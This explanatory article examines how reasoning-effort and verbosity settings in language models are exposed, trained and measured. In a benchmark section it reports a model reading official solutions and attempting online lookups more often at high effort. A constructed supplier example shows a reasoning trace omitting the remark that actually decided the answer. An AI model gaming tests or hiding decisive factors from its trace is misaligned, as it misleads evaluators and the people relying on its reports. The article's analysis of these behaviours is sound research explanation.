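# Do reasoning-effort and verbosity settings change how a language model thinks?

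## Effort settings, verbosity settings and the question they raise

Companies that sell large language models, which are programs that produce text, let users adjust how the models respond. A reasoning-effort setting is meant to control how much work a model does before it answers, and a verbosity setting is meant to control how long the answer is. Many products also show the user some of the work. The settings' names suggest that a model thinks harder or talks more as a person would. Testing whether anything in the model matches that description involves several separate questions.

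### One equation at two settings

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. To produce each token, the model runs the text so far through all of its layers once. This run is called a forward pass, and the numbers the layers compute during it are called activations. The model then adds the new token to the text and starts the next pass. For a given model, every pass takes roughly the same amount of arithmetic, increasing slightly as the text grows. A model that must answer immediately therefore has very few passes in which to work out the answer. Writing intermediate steps first gives it more passes, and the later passes can use the steps already written.

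A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate work before it answers. The full text of this work is called the reasoning trace. In *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, Raschka cautions that "reasoning" here means that the model outputs a trace and does not imply that it reasons as people do.

Given the equation x² + 4x + 4 = 0 at low effort, a reasoning model might write one line of trace, noting that the left side is (x + 2)², and answer x = −2. Google's developer documentation page *Thinking* shows a longer trace from Gemini 3.1 Pro at its default level, which is high. After solving the equation by factoring, the model runs the quadratic formula "just to be absolutely certain", completes the square, and substitutes −2 back into the original equation. In another Google example with the same equation and answer, 886 of the 1,525 tokens are thinking tokens, each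 of which took a forward pass.

The displayed reasoning is what the user sees of the trace, which may be all of it, a summary, or nothing. The text in Google's example is a summary. OpenAI charges developers for the raw trace but doesn't show it to them. According to OpenAI's guide to reasoning models, the trace can run from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens.

### Four controls that users confuse

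An effort setting, such as low, medium or high, is an input that indicates how much the model should reason. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* explains that the company's software writes the chosen value into the prompt. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models receive theirs in the system prompt, the text that a provider or developer places before the conversation, and Raschka presumes that GPT-5.6 works the same way. Models respond to the setting because developers trained them to. Anthropic's *Effort* calls it "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". Claude, Anthropic's model, still thinks about a sufficiently hard problem at low effort, and even at the highest level it can skip thinking when a request only passes along a search result.

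What the effort setting affects depends on the provider. Anthropic's setting covers the whole response, including tool calls (the model's requests to outside programs), so Claude makes fewer of them at low effort. On Claude Fable 5.2, however, the setting barely changes the length of replies, and Anthropic advises developers who want shorter ones to ask for them in the prompt. *Adjustable*, from the French company Mistral, describes a control with a "high" setting that returns a full trace and a "none" setting that makes the model think minimally and removes the trace from the response. The two settings therefore differ in what the product shows as well as in how much the model does.

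A verbosity setting controls the length and detail of the final answer. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) gives three example answers to the question of why the sky is blue. All three explain that air molecules scatter short wavelengths of light more strongly than long ones. The low-verbosity answer is a single paragraph, while the high-verbosity answer adds sections on violet light, sunsets, haze and the skies of other planets. An explicit instruction overrides the setting, so a request for a five-paragraph essay should produce five paragraphs at every level, though their length may vary.

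In a tutorial for the same models, OpenAI asked for a poem about a boy and his first dog at each level and counted 560, 849 and 1,288 output tokens. The company concludes that the setting preserves correctness and reasoning quality, but its evidence is weak because it used only two prompts, the poem and a sorting program, and did not score the answers. OpenAI also counts hidden reasoning as output, so the token counts include any reasoning the model did before writing the poem.

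A token budget is a limit that software outside the model enforces on the length of the trace. Raschka describes a simple version in Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen3. When the trace reaches the chosen threshold, the software stops it, inserts an instruction to stop thinking, and has the model continue with its answer. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google enforce a broader limit that covers the trace and the answer together. Google's *Gemini thinking* describes this limit as a hard cutoff that doesn't change how the model allocates its thinking. A developer who sets the limit too low can pay for the reasoning tokens and get no answer.

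Some controls called "budgets" are softer than that. Older Claude models accept a number of thinking tokens, which Anthropic's *Extended thinking* describes as a target that the model may miss. Claude 4.7 and later models reject the parameter. Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a test feature that gives the model a running countdown of the tokens left for a whole multi-step job. The model can use the countdown to pace itself, which it cannot do with a cutoff it never sees, but Claude may decline to start if the budget is far too small for the job.

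The remaining controls are switching to another model and running several attempts in parallel. Switching models replaces the weights, the numbers fixed by training, whereas changing the effort setting leaves them alone. Product menus make this difference easy to miss. In the Claude app, according to Anthropic's instructions, users open the effort menu by clicking the model's name. When OpenAI launched GPT-5, the version that developers could run at minimal effort was a different model from the non-reasoning one in ChatGPT, although both were called GPT-5.

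Developers can use parallel attempts without changing the model's weights or effort level. In majority voting, a developer asks the model the same question several times and keeps the most frequent answer. OpenAI sells a "pro" mode that performs more model work before returning one answer, and developers choose it independently of the effort level. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* explains that GPT-6 Astra can also divide a job among subagents, which are additional model instances that work at the same time. These processes generate several traces for one answer, so it makes little sense to ask whether "the" trace produced it.

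### Current levels and their history

OpenAI's effort settings are "none", "minimal", "low", "medium", "high", "xhigh" (extra high) and "max", though each model accepts only some of them. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI recommends for most reasoning work, does not accept "none". Google calls its effort setting a thinking level. Gemini 4 Argon has "low", "medium" and "high", according to Google's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*, and Google lists a fourth level for the version of Gemini 4 Neon offered to approved cybersecurity teams.

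| Model | Effort levels | Default |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol (OpenAI) | low, medium, high, xhigh, max | medium |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | low, medium, high, xhigh, max | high |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | low, medium, high, xhigh, max | medium |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | low, medium, high | medium |
| Gemini 4 Neon for cyber (Google) | low, medium, high, xhigh | high |

The same word in the table can stand for different amounts on different models. Anthropic warns that a given level produces a different amount of thinking on Claude Sonnet 5.5 than on its predecessor, Sonnet 5, and "high" at one company has no fixed relation to "high" at another.

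These scales developed quickly. OpenAI's o1 popularised reasoning models in 2024. About four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which wrote long responses even to simple prompts and had no built-in way to turn the reasoning off. Developers using OpenAI's models could already choose low, medium or high effort when GPT-5 added the minimal level and the verbosity parameter in August 2025. That November, Anthropic introduced an effort parameter with Claude Opus 4.5. In the same month, Google replaced the numerical thinking budgets of Gemini 2.5 with named levels for Gemini 3, which Google's *New Gemini API updates for Gemini 3* describes as relative guidelines with no guaranteed token count. OpenAI also extended its scale at both ends. GPT-5.1 added the level none, and xhigh became standard on the models after GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, according to Microsoft's *ReasoningEffort type*.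 GPT-5.6 added max in 2026, and each of its three sizes had five or six levels. Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced Google's latest model on 18 November in *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon*.

### What "self-reported effort" can mean

When people talk about the effort a model reports, they may mean the label on the product, the setting the model states when asked, or the effort its visible reasoning seems to show. These are easy to confuse, but they are based on quite different things.

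The label, such as "High" in the Claude app, shows only the setting the user requested. Anthropic states that no level guarantees any thinking on a given request.

A self-report is anything a model states about its settings, its effort or how it reached an answer. Suppose a user asks a model for its effort level and it correctly replies "high". If the provider's software wrote the value into the prompt, the model may have copied it from there, just as it could repeat the user's name. The correct reply would then show that the model can read its input. Showing that the model has any access to how much work it is doing would take a different test.

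The length and tone of visible reasoning give an impression of effort. In Google's quadratic equation example, the text includes "Always, *always* confirm!", which sounds diligent. But that text is a summary, and a short summary can represent a long trace. Even a full trace can sound careful when the model hasn't checked its work carefully.

The reasoning-token count that providers report with each response depends on none of these. In one of Anthropic's samples, 312 of the model's 348 output tokens were thinking. The provider's software counts the tokens, so the figure doesn't rely on the model's own estimate.

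### Five claims

The question of whether these settings change how a model thinks covers at least five separate claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

1. **Higher effort means more computation.** Token counts are the natural test, since each token takes a forward pass.
2. **Higher effort means different computation.** In a trivial sense a longer trace always brings this about, because the later passes read different text and so have different activations. The claim worth testing is that the model performs other kinds of operation at high effort, for instance trying a second method where at low effort it would have stopped.
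3. **Higher effort gives better answers.** To test this, someone has to score the answers, and the result may vary with the task.
4. **The answer depends on the trace.** This is causal dependence: the answer would change if someone changed the content of the trace.
5. **The trace discloses what produced the answer.** Disclosure means that the trace mentions the factors that in fact moved the answer.

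Researchers often use one word, faithfulness, for both causal dependence and disclosure. An invented case shows why that can mislead.

A company asks a reasoning model to choose between two suppliers, A and B. The prompt contains both bids and, in passing, a remark that the manager has always liked B. At low effort, the model writes 40 tokens of trace and picks B. At high effort, it writes 2,000 tokens on price, delivery times and warranties, without mentioning the manager, and picks B again. An engineer then deletes the remark about the manager and reruns the request several times at high effort, and the model picks A every time.

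The model certainly did more computation, producing fifty times as many tokens. Disclosure failed because the trace omitted the remark that changed the answer. If A was the better bid, the extra computation did not improve the answer either.

The answer could still depend causally on the written trace. Suppose the engineer restores the remark, edits the 2,000-token trace so that the comparison of warranties favours A, and has the model continue from there. If the model now picks A, the answer did depend on the written comparison. The remark had biased the comparison, which then determined the choice. A manager who read the original trace would have seen most of the steps that led to the decision, but not the remark that started them.

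The reverse can also happen. A model might state in its trace that it is giving weight to the manager's preference for B, and then choose B for that reason. The trace would disclose what influenced the answer, and the answer would depend on the reasoning in the trace, but the company would still end up with the worse supplier.

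## How a model is trained to obey an effort setting

A single line in the system prompt sets the effort level of OpenAI's gpt-oss models. The blog post *What Is Reasoning* shows the line for low effort, "Reasoning: low". Switching to high effort changes one word in that line without changing the model's weights.

Providers store the results of processing a prompt so that they don't have to repeat the work on the next request. According to the post, changing the effort setting makes the stored results useless, because the effort line comes near the start of the prompt and the results for everything after it depend on it. The post's author also suspects that OpenAI's closed models receive their effort setting as a number called "juice".

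A model that had never seen the effort line in training would be unlikely to write 200 tokens after "low" and 5,000 after "high". Developers therefore teach it the connection in post-training, the stage that follows general training on large amounts of text. OpenAI has not published how it did this for gpt-oss or GPT-5.6, as Raschka notes, and Anthropic has not published a recipe for Claude. The detailed accounts come from companies that release their models' weights, and even those accounts are incomplete. Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, compare several of these recipes and conclude that effort settings with the same name work through different mechanisms.

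### Teaching by example

One way to teach a model to obey an effort setting is supervised fine-tuning, in which developers adjust the model's weights to make text like their training examples more likely. Each example pairs a prompt containing an effort label with a response of the length they want for that label. After enough examples, the label alone makes a response of that length likely.

Alibaba trained Qwen3 to switch its reasoning on and off largely in this way. According to Raschka, Alibaba first trained it as an ordinary reasoning model and then fine-tuned it on a mixture of two kinds of example. In one kind, the prompt had a flag for thinking, and the response contained a trace and an answer. In the other, the prompt had a flag for no thinking, and the response opened with an empty thinking block (a trace's start marker followed immediately by its end marker) and then gave a short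 answer.

Users can type the no-thinking flag themselves, but the software around Qwen3 can turn thinking off more reliably by writing the empty thinking block at the start of the model's response. The model continues from there, and because its reasoning already looks finished, the most likely continuation is an answer.

NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra has a regular reasoning mode, a "medium-effort" mode that uses less computation, and an off switch. To create the medium-effort mode, NVIDIA fine-tuned the model on responses that gpt-oss-120B, the larger of OpenAI's open-weight models, had written at its own medium setting. Nemotron's medium-effort mode therefore partly imitates OpenAI's medium setting, and OpenAI has not explained how it created that setting. When a developer selects the mode, the software adds the words "reasoning effort: efficient" to the user's latest message.

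### Charging for tokens

Supervised examples fix the length of a response in advance. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own attempts, software gives each one a score called the reward, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. The reward for DeepSeek's R1 had two parts, one for a correct final answer and one for placing the trace between the right markers. To teach effort, developers can add a length penalty to the reward and vary the penalty with the setting.

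Thinking Machines did this with Inkling, an open-weight model released in July 2026. Inkling's effort setting is a number from 0.0 up to, but not including, 1.0. Thinking Machines' *Thinking effort* lists presets of 0.3 for low, 0.6 for medium, 0.9 for high and 0.99 for xhigh, and the company's software inserts the chosen number as a system message. During reinforcement learning, which took more than 30 million attempts, Thinking Machines varied the number in that message and changed the cost of each token to match. The company hasn't published its formula, but Raschka thinks that the reward was probably something like this:

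reward = correctness − λ(e) × number of tokens

Here e is the requested effort and λ(e) is the cost per token, which is larger when e is small.

A simplified calculation shows how such a reward produces two different behaviours from one model. Suppose a correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores 0, and each token subtracts a small fixed amount c. On some problem, a 500-token trace reaches the right answer 70% of the time and a 5,000-token trace reaches it 90% of the time. The average reward is then 0.7 − 500c for the short trace and 0.9 − 5,000c for the long one.

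| Cost per token | Average reward, 500 tokens | Average reward, 5,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.695 | 0.85 |
| 0.0001 | 0.65 | 0.40 |

The long trace scores higher at the lower per-token penalty, and the short trace scores higher at the higher one. They score the same when the penalty is 0.2 ÷ 4,500, or about 0.000044 per token, because the 4,500 additional tokens then subtract as much as the 20 percentage points of accuracy add. If the prompt contains a high effort value whenever the penalty is low and a low effort value whenever it is high, the model learns to write long traces after high values and short traces after low ones. Real training involves many problems and every possible trace length, and the penalty need not increase linearly with length.

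The best length also depends on the problem. On an easier problem, the short trace might be right 95% of the time and the long trace 97%. With a length penalty of 0.00001, the short trace now scores higher, at 0.945 against 0.92. In principle, a single effort level could therefore produce short traces on easy problems and long ones on hard problems. Researchers disagree about how trained models behave. Sun and colleagues found that effort acts more like a fixed multiplier on computation, while *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) interprets it as an upper limit.

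Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind Kimi K3, used a sudden penalty for exceeding a token budget, whereas Inkling's penalty is gradual. According to Raschka, the researchers estimated a budget for each problem. On simple tasks with checkable answers, a response within the budget scored 1 if correct and 0 if incorrect, while any response over the budget scored −1. In agentic tasks, where the model works through many steps with outside programs, the budget also covers what the model writes in its tool calls, according to Sun and colleagues.

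In the example above, a budget of 4,000 tokens would give the long trace a reward of −1 every time, while the short trace would still average 0.7. Raising the budget to 6,000 would make the long trace the better choice again, at 0.9. Below the limit, length doesn't affect the reward, so a 3,900-token trace gets the same reward as a 500-token trace of equal accuracy. But if the long trace exceeded its budget in more than about one attempt in ten, its average reward would fall below that of the short trace, so training favors stopping well before the limit.

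Penalties of this kind can harm a model. In its report on an earlier model, Kimi K2.5, Moonshot warns that training with a fixed token budget can make a model so used to short solutions that it no longer benefits from additional tokens. The company's remedy, Toggle, alternates between training with a budget and training without one. It also applies the budget to a problem only after the model's accuracy on that problem has passed a threshold, so that the model learns to solve the problem before it learns to be brief. In a test on the model K2 Thinking, Toggle reduced the number of tokens by 25 to 30% with little change in benchmark scores. Toggle makes the model use fewer tokens by default, but it doesn't give users a setting to adjust.

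Another weakness of budgets stated in tokens is that someone has to know how hard a problem is before choosing one. Kleinman, Trager and colleagues (2025), at Amazon Web Services, trained models to use a requested fraction of their own current average length, so a user can ask for half the usual length without knowing what it is.

### Separate specialists merged into one model

Thinking Machines trained one model on all effort values together, while DeepSeek trained separate models and merged them afterwards. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes three modes: Non-think, Think High and Think Max. During reinforcement learning, each mode had its own length penalty and context window (the maximum amount of text the model can work with). Think Max had a longer window and a smaller penalty than Think High. Its system prompt also starts with an instruction that begins "Reasoning Effort: Absolute maximum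 with no shortcuts permitted."

DeepSeek borrows terms from human psychology to describe the modes, saying that Non-think gives "fast, intuitive responses" and Think High performs "conscious logical analysis". The differences in training that the report documents are a penalty, a window, a response format and, for Think Max, an instruction. These differences don't justify calling one mode intuitive and another conscious.

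To combine its specialists, DeepSeek used distillation, in which a "student" model learns to reproduce the output of "teacher" models. The student writes a response of its own. For each position in that response, a teacher supplies the probability it would have given to every possible next token, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. DeepSeek writes the quantity to be minimised as

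L(θ) = Σᵢ wᵢ · D_KL(π_θ ‖ π_Eᵢ)

where π_θ is the student, π_Eᵢ is the i-th teacher and wᵢ is the weight that the developers give to that teacher. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are and equals zero when they match. Because the student writes the text, the teachers correct it in the situations that it actually gets into, including those that follow from its own mistakes.

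More than ten teacher models, including specialists in subjects such as mathematics and programming, contributed to the final DeepSeek-V4 models. As Raschka points out, the report doesn't give enough detail about how the effort modes relate to the subject specialists for an outsider to work out which teacher taught what.

For Kimi K3, Moonshot first trained a max-effort specialist with a generous token budget, then lowered the budget to produce high-effort and low-effort versions. It did this separately for general tasks, general agents and coding agents, which produced nine specialists, and then distilled them into a single model. Customers use the same weights whichever effort level they choose, and an instruction in the prompt determines which specialist's behaviour the model reproduces.

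### Training for interrupted traces

When outside software enforces a token budget, the model may have to answer after its reasoning trace has been cut off halfway through a calculation, a situation that rarely occurs in ordinary training text.

NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3 Ultra to answer after its reasoning had been cut short. It took complete reasoning traces, cut them off at random points and attached the original final answers. It did not train the model to predict the marker that closes each shortened trace, so the model did not learn to end its own reasoning at random points.

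The original answers in these examples came from complete traces. If the cut removes the step that established the answer, the example teaches the model to give the right answer after reasoning that doesn't yet support it. This doesn't show how much Nemotron relies on its trace when nobody interrupts it.

Qwen3 can also answer after its reasoning trace is interrupted, although Alibaba did not explicitly train it to do so. The ability appeared after the training stage that mixed thinking and non-thinking examples. This may be because the model had learned to answer after both full and empty traces, and could therefore answer after partial ones too.

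### Why a setting can change the method

Through this training, the model learns a policy, which in reinforcement learning is a rule that assigns probabilities to possible next actions. For a language model, the actions are tokens. The effort text is part of the policy's input, so it can affect any choice the model makes, including whether to try a second method, check a result or look something up, as well as when to stop writing. A habit of checking every result may add enough correct answers to raise the reward when the penalty per token is small, but lower the reward when the penalty is large.

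Sun and colleagues gave models the same software-repair tasks at different effort levels and found large differences in method. The tasks came from SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark whose original version lets models see the project's history, which sometimes contains the official solution. GPT-5.6 Sol read the official solution in 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at xhigh. After the researchers removed the history and restricted internet access, it still tried to look up answers online in 9.1% of tasks at low effort and 68.2% at xhigh, but the restrictions blocked these attempts.

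The researchers also had Claude Sonnet 5 label the steps that eight models took. On the corrected version of the benchmark, every model checked its work more often at its highest effort level than at its lowest. Longer runs could account for the extra checks, but evaluation also changed the most when the researchers measured what share of the labelled text went to each of ten kinds of behaviour. The labels are one model's judgement, and each model attempted each task only once per level, but a rise from 15.9% to 75.0% is hard to attribute to chance. OpenAI hasn't published its training method, so outsiders can't tell which part of it caused the rise.

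The published rewards favor correct answers, penalize length and sometimes require a particular format, but none has a term for whether the trace accurately describes the computation that produced the answer. Two traces of the same length that lead to the same answer earn the same reward, even if only one mentions the decisive consideration. DeepSeek's developers tried using the content of the trace as a training signal for R1, but dropped it after finding that it didn't help.

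The Think Max instruction asks the model to write out its "entire deliberation process", including the hypotheses it rejects, which may well produce more text about hypotheses. Making that text accurate would require a way to compare it with what happened inside the model, and DeepSeek's description of its effort modes doesn't include one.

A per-token penalty can also change how a trace is written. Thinking Machines noticed that Inkling's traces became terser as training went on, dropping words needed only for grammar, but remained comprehensible. Its final answers kept their normal style. The reward did not target style, and the company attributes the change to efficiency alone. The result isn't surprising, since the reward penalized each token and gave no credit for full sentences.

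### Whether the setting is "only a prompt"

When the setting is a line of text, it can look like just a prompt that anyone could have typed. The Think Max instruction, for example, reads like the advice that users have been adding to their own prompts for years.

Raschka replies that the same words would not have the same effect on just any model, because in DeepSeek-V4 they trigger a behaviour that the developers created in post-training. The argument is convincing, though Raschka offers no measurements for it. A direct test would be to give a model the instruction before and after the effort training and compare the token counts. The instruction would probably have some effect even before the training, because any model that follows instructions can respond to a request for thoroughness.

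Inkling is a clearer case because its system message may contain nothing more than a thinking effort level of 0.8. A model can't tell from ordinary language how many tokens to use at 0.8, or how many fewer at 0.3, so it could only learn this from training that tied the numbers to different penalties on token use.

The objection is right that text can influence a model without forcing it to comply. Thinking Machines warns that an effort of 0.0 steers Inkling away from reasoning but doesn't prevent it, and that a higher value doesn't always produce a longer response. When Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines* (2026) tried the model on a bar exam question, it used 1,117 tokens at medium effort, 2,137 at high and 1,676 at max. These look like single runs, and length varies from run to run. The trend is easier to see in averages, and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) shows output length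 increasing steadily with the effort level on both reasoning and agentic benchmarks.

The number behind a named effort level depends on the software. Hugging Face's test treated "medium" as 0.7, whereas Thinking Machines' own preset is 0.6, so two people can choose medium effort for the same model and send it different numbers.

### How far ordinary instructions shift the effort

The policy responds to the whole prompt, so a user's own words can also push the same behaviour up or down. The size of this effect is poorly documented. *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (2025), a guide for life scientists, recommends telling models to "think hard" and reports more consistent results from doing so, but gives no token counts. In its example, ChatGPT was asked to count the references in a document. It thought for less than five seconds and gave a wrong number, then thought for about 400 seconds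 in a new conversation and got it right. The guide attributes the longer second attempt to the model's own choice, so the example shows how much thinking time can vary between conversations but doesn't isolate the effect of the instruction.

The best numbers come from a small test in *Think harder*, by the software company Raindrop. The tester gave several models three easy maths problems, such as counting the arrangements of the letters in MISSISSIPPI. Some prompts asked the model to think hard and check its work carefully, and others asked it to keep its reasoning brief.

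At low effort, GPT-5.6 Sol used an average of 60 reasoning tokens, or 114 when the user's message included "think hard". At high effort without the phrase, it used 113. Adding the phrase at low effort thus had about the same effect as raising the setting from low to high. At the highest setting, the phrase raised the average from 144 to 210.

Claude Opus 5 responded differently. At low effort, the instruction raised its total from 424 tokens to 704, more than the 662 it used at high effort without the instruction, but its reasoning tokens rose only from 42 to 54. Almost all of the increase was outside the trace, and Raindrop suggests that the model was doing more of its reasoning in the answer. Total tokens and reasoning tokens therefore give very different estimates of how much harder Opus 5 thought.

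The position of the instruction mattered too. In 23 of 26 combinations of model and effort level, the model produced more tokens when "think hard" was in the user's message than when it was in the system prompt. In 22 of the 26, it produced fewer tokens when the request for brevity was in the user's message.

These results probably exaggerate how well instructions compete with settings, because the settings have little effect on easy problems. Going from low to max added only 84 reasoning tokens to GPT-5.6 Sol's average. On arithmetic, the two models in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* also wrote traces of nearly the same length at every effort level. Raindrop's test included no problems where high effort adds thousands of tokens, and on those "think hard" might close much less of the gap.

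## What changes inside the model when effort is raised

Raising the effort setting adds computation only through additional forward passes, which the model runs to write more tokens. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has 36 layers, and every token goes through all 36 whether the system prompt sets effort to low or high. Writing 1,000 tokens therefore takes 36,000 layer computations (36 × 1,000), and writing 10,000 tokens takes 360,000.

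Token counts can't show whether the model also performs other kinds of operation at high effort, so researchers have turned to the activations.

### What extra tokens make possible

Within one forward pass, results move only from lower layers to higher ones. Layer 20 can use what the layers below it computed for this token and earlier ones, but layer 1 can't use anything layer 36 computes. A long calculation in which each step depends on the one before can therefore need more layers than the model has. Writing a token gets around this limit because the next pass takes that token as input at layer 1.

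Suppose someone rearranges five cups 1,000 times and asks a model for the final order. Each step is easy if the model writes down the new order after every rearrangement, but a model that must answer at once has to combine all 1,000 within its 36 layers.

In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2024), Merrill and Sabharwal analysed this limit for transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models. A transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, which are those that certain circuits of fixed depth can solve. Most complexity theorists believe that the cup problem lies outside this class when the number of rearrangements can grow without limit. If the transformer can write intermediate tokens in proportion to the length of the input, it can solve the cup problem and any other problem that only requires tracking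 a fixed number of possible states. If the number of tokens can grow polynomially with the input length, it can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

The same year, Li and colleagues proved in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that T intermediate tokens are enough to simulate any circuit with T logic gates. They also trained small transformers on tasks like the cup problem, and the shallow ones did far better when they could write intermediate steps.

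These proofs show that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them or that a model at high effort uses its extra tokens this way.

Tokens can also help without carrying any intermediate result. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, also from 2024, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman trained small transformers to decide whether any three items in a list add up to zero. With a row of meaningless dots before the answer, the model solved problems that a similar model failed when it had to answer at once. Each dot gives the model another run through its layers, in which it can compare some of the items, and the answer can then draw on all of these comparisons. Because the next input is a dot whatever the model has worked out, this extra work happens in parallel and doesn't lengthen the chain of dependent steps.

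The models learned to use the dots only when trained on data designed to teach this. Some later models seem to have learned to use similar filler in ordinary training. Greenblatt reported in December 2025 that several, including Claude Opus 4.5, solved more maths problems without visible reasoning when the prompt contained filler such as consecutive numbers.

Extra tokens could therefore improve an answer through their content or just by letting the model do more computation, and the token count alone doesn't distinguish between the two.

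### How late a prediction settles

Besides counting tokens, researchers can look at how much work seems to go into each one. *Think Deep, Not Just Long* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) measures how far up through the layers the model's prediction keeps changing. A model normally converts only its last layer's activations into probabilities for the next token, but researchers can apply the same conversion to an earlier layer to see what the model would have predicted if it had stopped there.

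Chen and colleagues compared each layer's prediction with the final one using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities match and grows as they differ. A token settles at the first layer where this distance has fallen to 0.5 or less. If that happens in roughly the last 15% of the layers, it counts as a deep-thinking token. The deep-thinking ratio (DTR) is the share of such tokens in a response:

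DTR = (1/T) Σₜ 1[cₜ ≥ ⌈0.85 × L⌉]

T is the number of tokens, L the number of layers and cₜ the layer at which token t settles. The term 1[…] equals 1 when the condition in the brackets holds and 0 when it doesn't. In a 36-layer model, 0.85 × 36 is 30.6, so a token counts only if it settles at layer 31 or later.

In one response from gpt-oss-120b at high effort, words such as "and" and "is" often settled early, while tokens that followed "+" or "=" settled late. The answer, "13", settled earlier when the model repeated it than when it first appeared. These patterns make it plausible that the ratio reflects where the difficult steps are. It doesn't measure how much computation the model does, because a token that settles at layer 10 still goes through the other 26 layers. Those layers may also prepare information for later tokens, which wouldn't show up in the prediction of the next token.

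Chen and colleagues ran gpt-oss-120b at low, medium and high effort on AIME 2025, a maths competition, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. As effort rose, accuracy rose and the deep-thinking ratio fell. The researchers suggest that higher effort moves computation from depth to length, with the model spreading the problem over more tokens so that each token needs less revision.

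The ratio might instead fall because long traces contain more restating and rechecking, which produces tokens that are easy to predict, like the repeated "13". In that case, it would fall even if the model worked on the difficult steps exactly as before. Chen and colleagues warn that the ratio may not be comparable between modes of the same model.

The total number of deep-thinking tokens can also rank responses in the opposite order from the ratio. Chen and colleagues print two responses from gpt-oss-120b, both at medium effort, to an AIME geometry problem whose correct answer is 293.

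| Response | Tokens | Deep-thinking ratio | Deep-thinking tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (293) | 3,725 | 19.0% | about 708 |
| Wrong (207) | 27,724 | 13.9% | about 3,854 |

The correct response had the higher ratio, but the wrong response had a total more than five times as large. The wrong response ended with the remark "Given limited time, I will output placeholder." The ratio describes the average token and the total describes the whole response, so neither is a better measure of the model's effort.

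Among responses written at the same effort level, the ratio predicted accuracy better than length did. Chen and colleagues tested eight combinations of model and effort level on four benchmarks, with 25 responses to each question. For each benchmark, they sorted the responses into five groups by ratio and correlated the ratio with the groups' average accuracy, then did the same for token count. The mean correlation was 0.69 for the ratio and −0.59 for token count, so longer responses were usually less accurate. Token count correlated positively with accuracy in only three of the 32 cases, all with gpt-oss-120b at low effort, where a short trace may sometimes mean the model stopped too soon.

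Averaging responses into five groups removes most of the scatter, so the correlation looks stronger than it would across individual responses. A value of 0.69 therefore doesn't mean that the ratio predicts whether a particular answer is right. The groups also seem to mix easy and hard questions. Hard questions tend to produce both longer traces and more mistakes, which would give a negative correlation between length and accuracy even if longer traces didn't cause mistakes.

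Another of the paper's experiments avoids this problem by comparing responses to the same question. The researchers collected 48 responses per question and took a majority vote among the shortest half and another among the longest half. For gpt-oss-120b at medium effort, the shortest half did better on all four benchmarks, but only by 0.1 to 4.0 percentage points. Voting hides some of the difference between individual responses, but the small gap still suggests that question difficulty accounts for a good part of the −0.59.

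The ratio can help select good answers. When the researchers kept the half of the 48 responses with the highest ratios over their first 50 tokens, a vote among those matched or beat a vote among all 48 and needed about half the tokens. But the ratio's correlation with accuracy depends on how they define distance. On AIME 2025, it was 0.87 with the Jensen–Shannon divergence and −0.70 with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which they attribute to the numerical instability of the Kullback–Leibler divergence. They also chose the thresholds of 0.5 and 0.85 partly because these gave a strong, stable correlation. That is reasonable for a tool that selects good answers, but it makes the ratio less convincing as a general measure of effort.

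### The same game at low and high effort

The closest thing to a direct test is *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026), in which people and language models played a game with four buttons. One button shows red 90% of the time, and the other three show red half the time. The player tests one button per round for 2 to 15 rounds and then says which button is biased. Some buttons disappear in some rounds. The tests earn nothing, so the game separates gathering evidence from drawing a conclusion.

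The researchers show what gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of OpenAI's open-weight models, wrote at two effort levels after the same 15 rounds:

| Button | Red | Green | Relative odds of being the biased button |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 1.17 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0.36 |
| C | 5 | 2 | 0.76 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 0.36 |

Each red result multiplies a button's odds by 0.9 ÷ 0.5, or 1.8, and each green result multiplies them by 0.1 ÷ 0.5, or 0.2. Button A therefore has about a 44% chance of being the biased one, and C about 29%. The biased button was A.

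At low effort, the model's trace noted that C had come up red twice, which describes only the first two rounds, and concluded that it was probably C. At high effort, the model listed every round, worked out the proportion of reds for each button, chose A because 3/4 is larger than 5/7, and then counted everything again. This method is still not optimal, because it would choose a button that was red on its only test over one that was red nine times out of ten.

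To see whether differences like this were systematic, Guiomar and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the choices each language model made over 1,400 games at each effort level. Two of its parameters matter most for the final choice. The first, β, describes how the player weighs evidence from different rounds. The player's belief is a weighted sum

h = Σᵤ wᵤ · Δhᵤ

where Δhᵤ is the change that the evidence in round u should make and wᵤ is the weight that the player gives it. When β is 0, every round has a weight of 1. When β is negative, wᵤ is exp[β(u − 1)], so early rounds dominate. At β = −0.5, for example, the fifth round counts for only 14% as much as the first. A positive β favours recent rounds.

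The second parameter, κ, describes how closely the final choice follows the belief. If the player has no built-in preference for particular letters, it chooses button k with a probability proportional to exp(κhₖ). At κ = 0 the player ignores the evidence, and at a very large κ it always picks the button the evidence favours.

Eight models played at both low and high effort. At high effort, β usually moved closer to 0 and κ increased, so the models weighed the rounds more evenly and acted on the result more consistently. These parameters describe the models' choices but don't show how the models arrived at them. For example, a model that tallied everything in some games and guessed in others might produce a similar fit to one that always used a rough tally.

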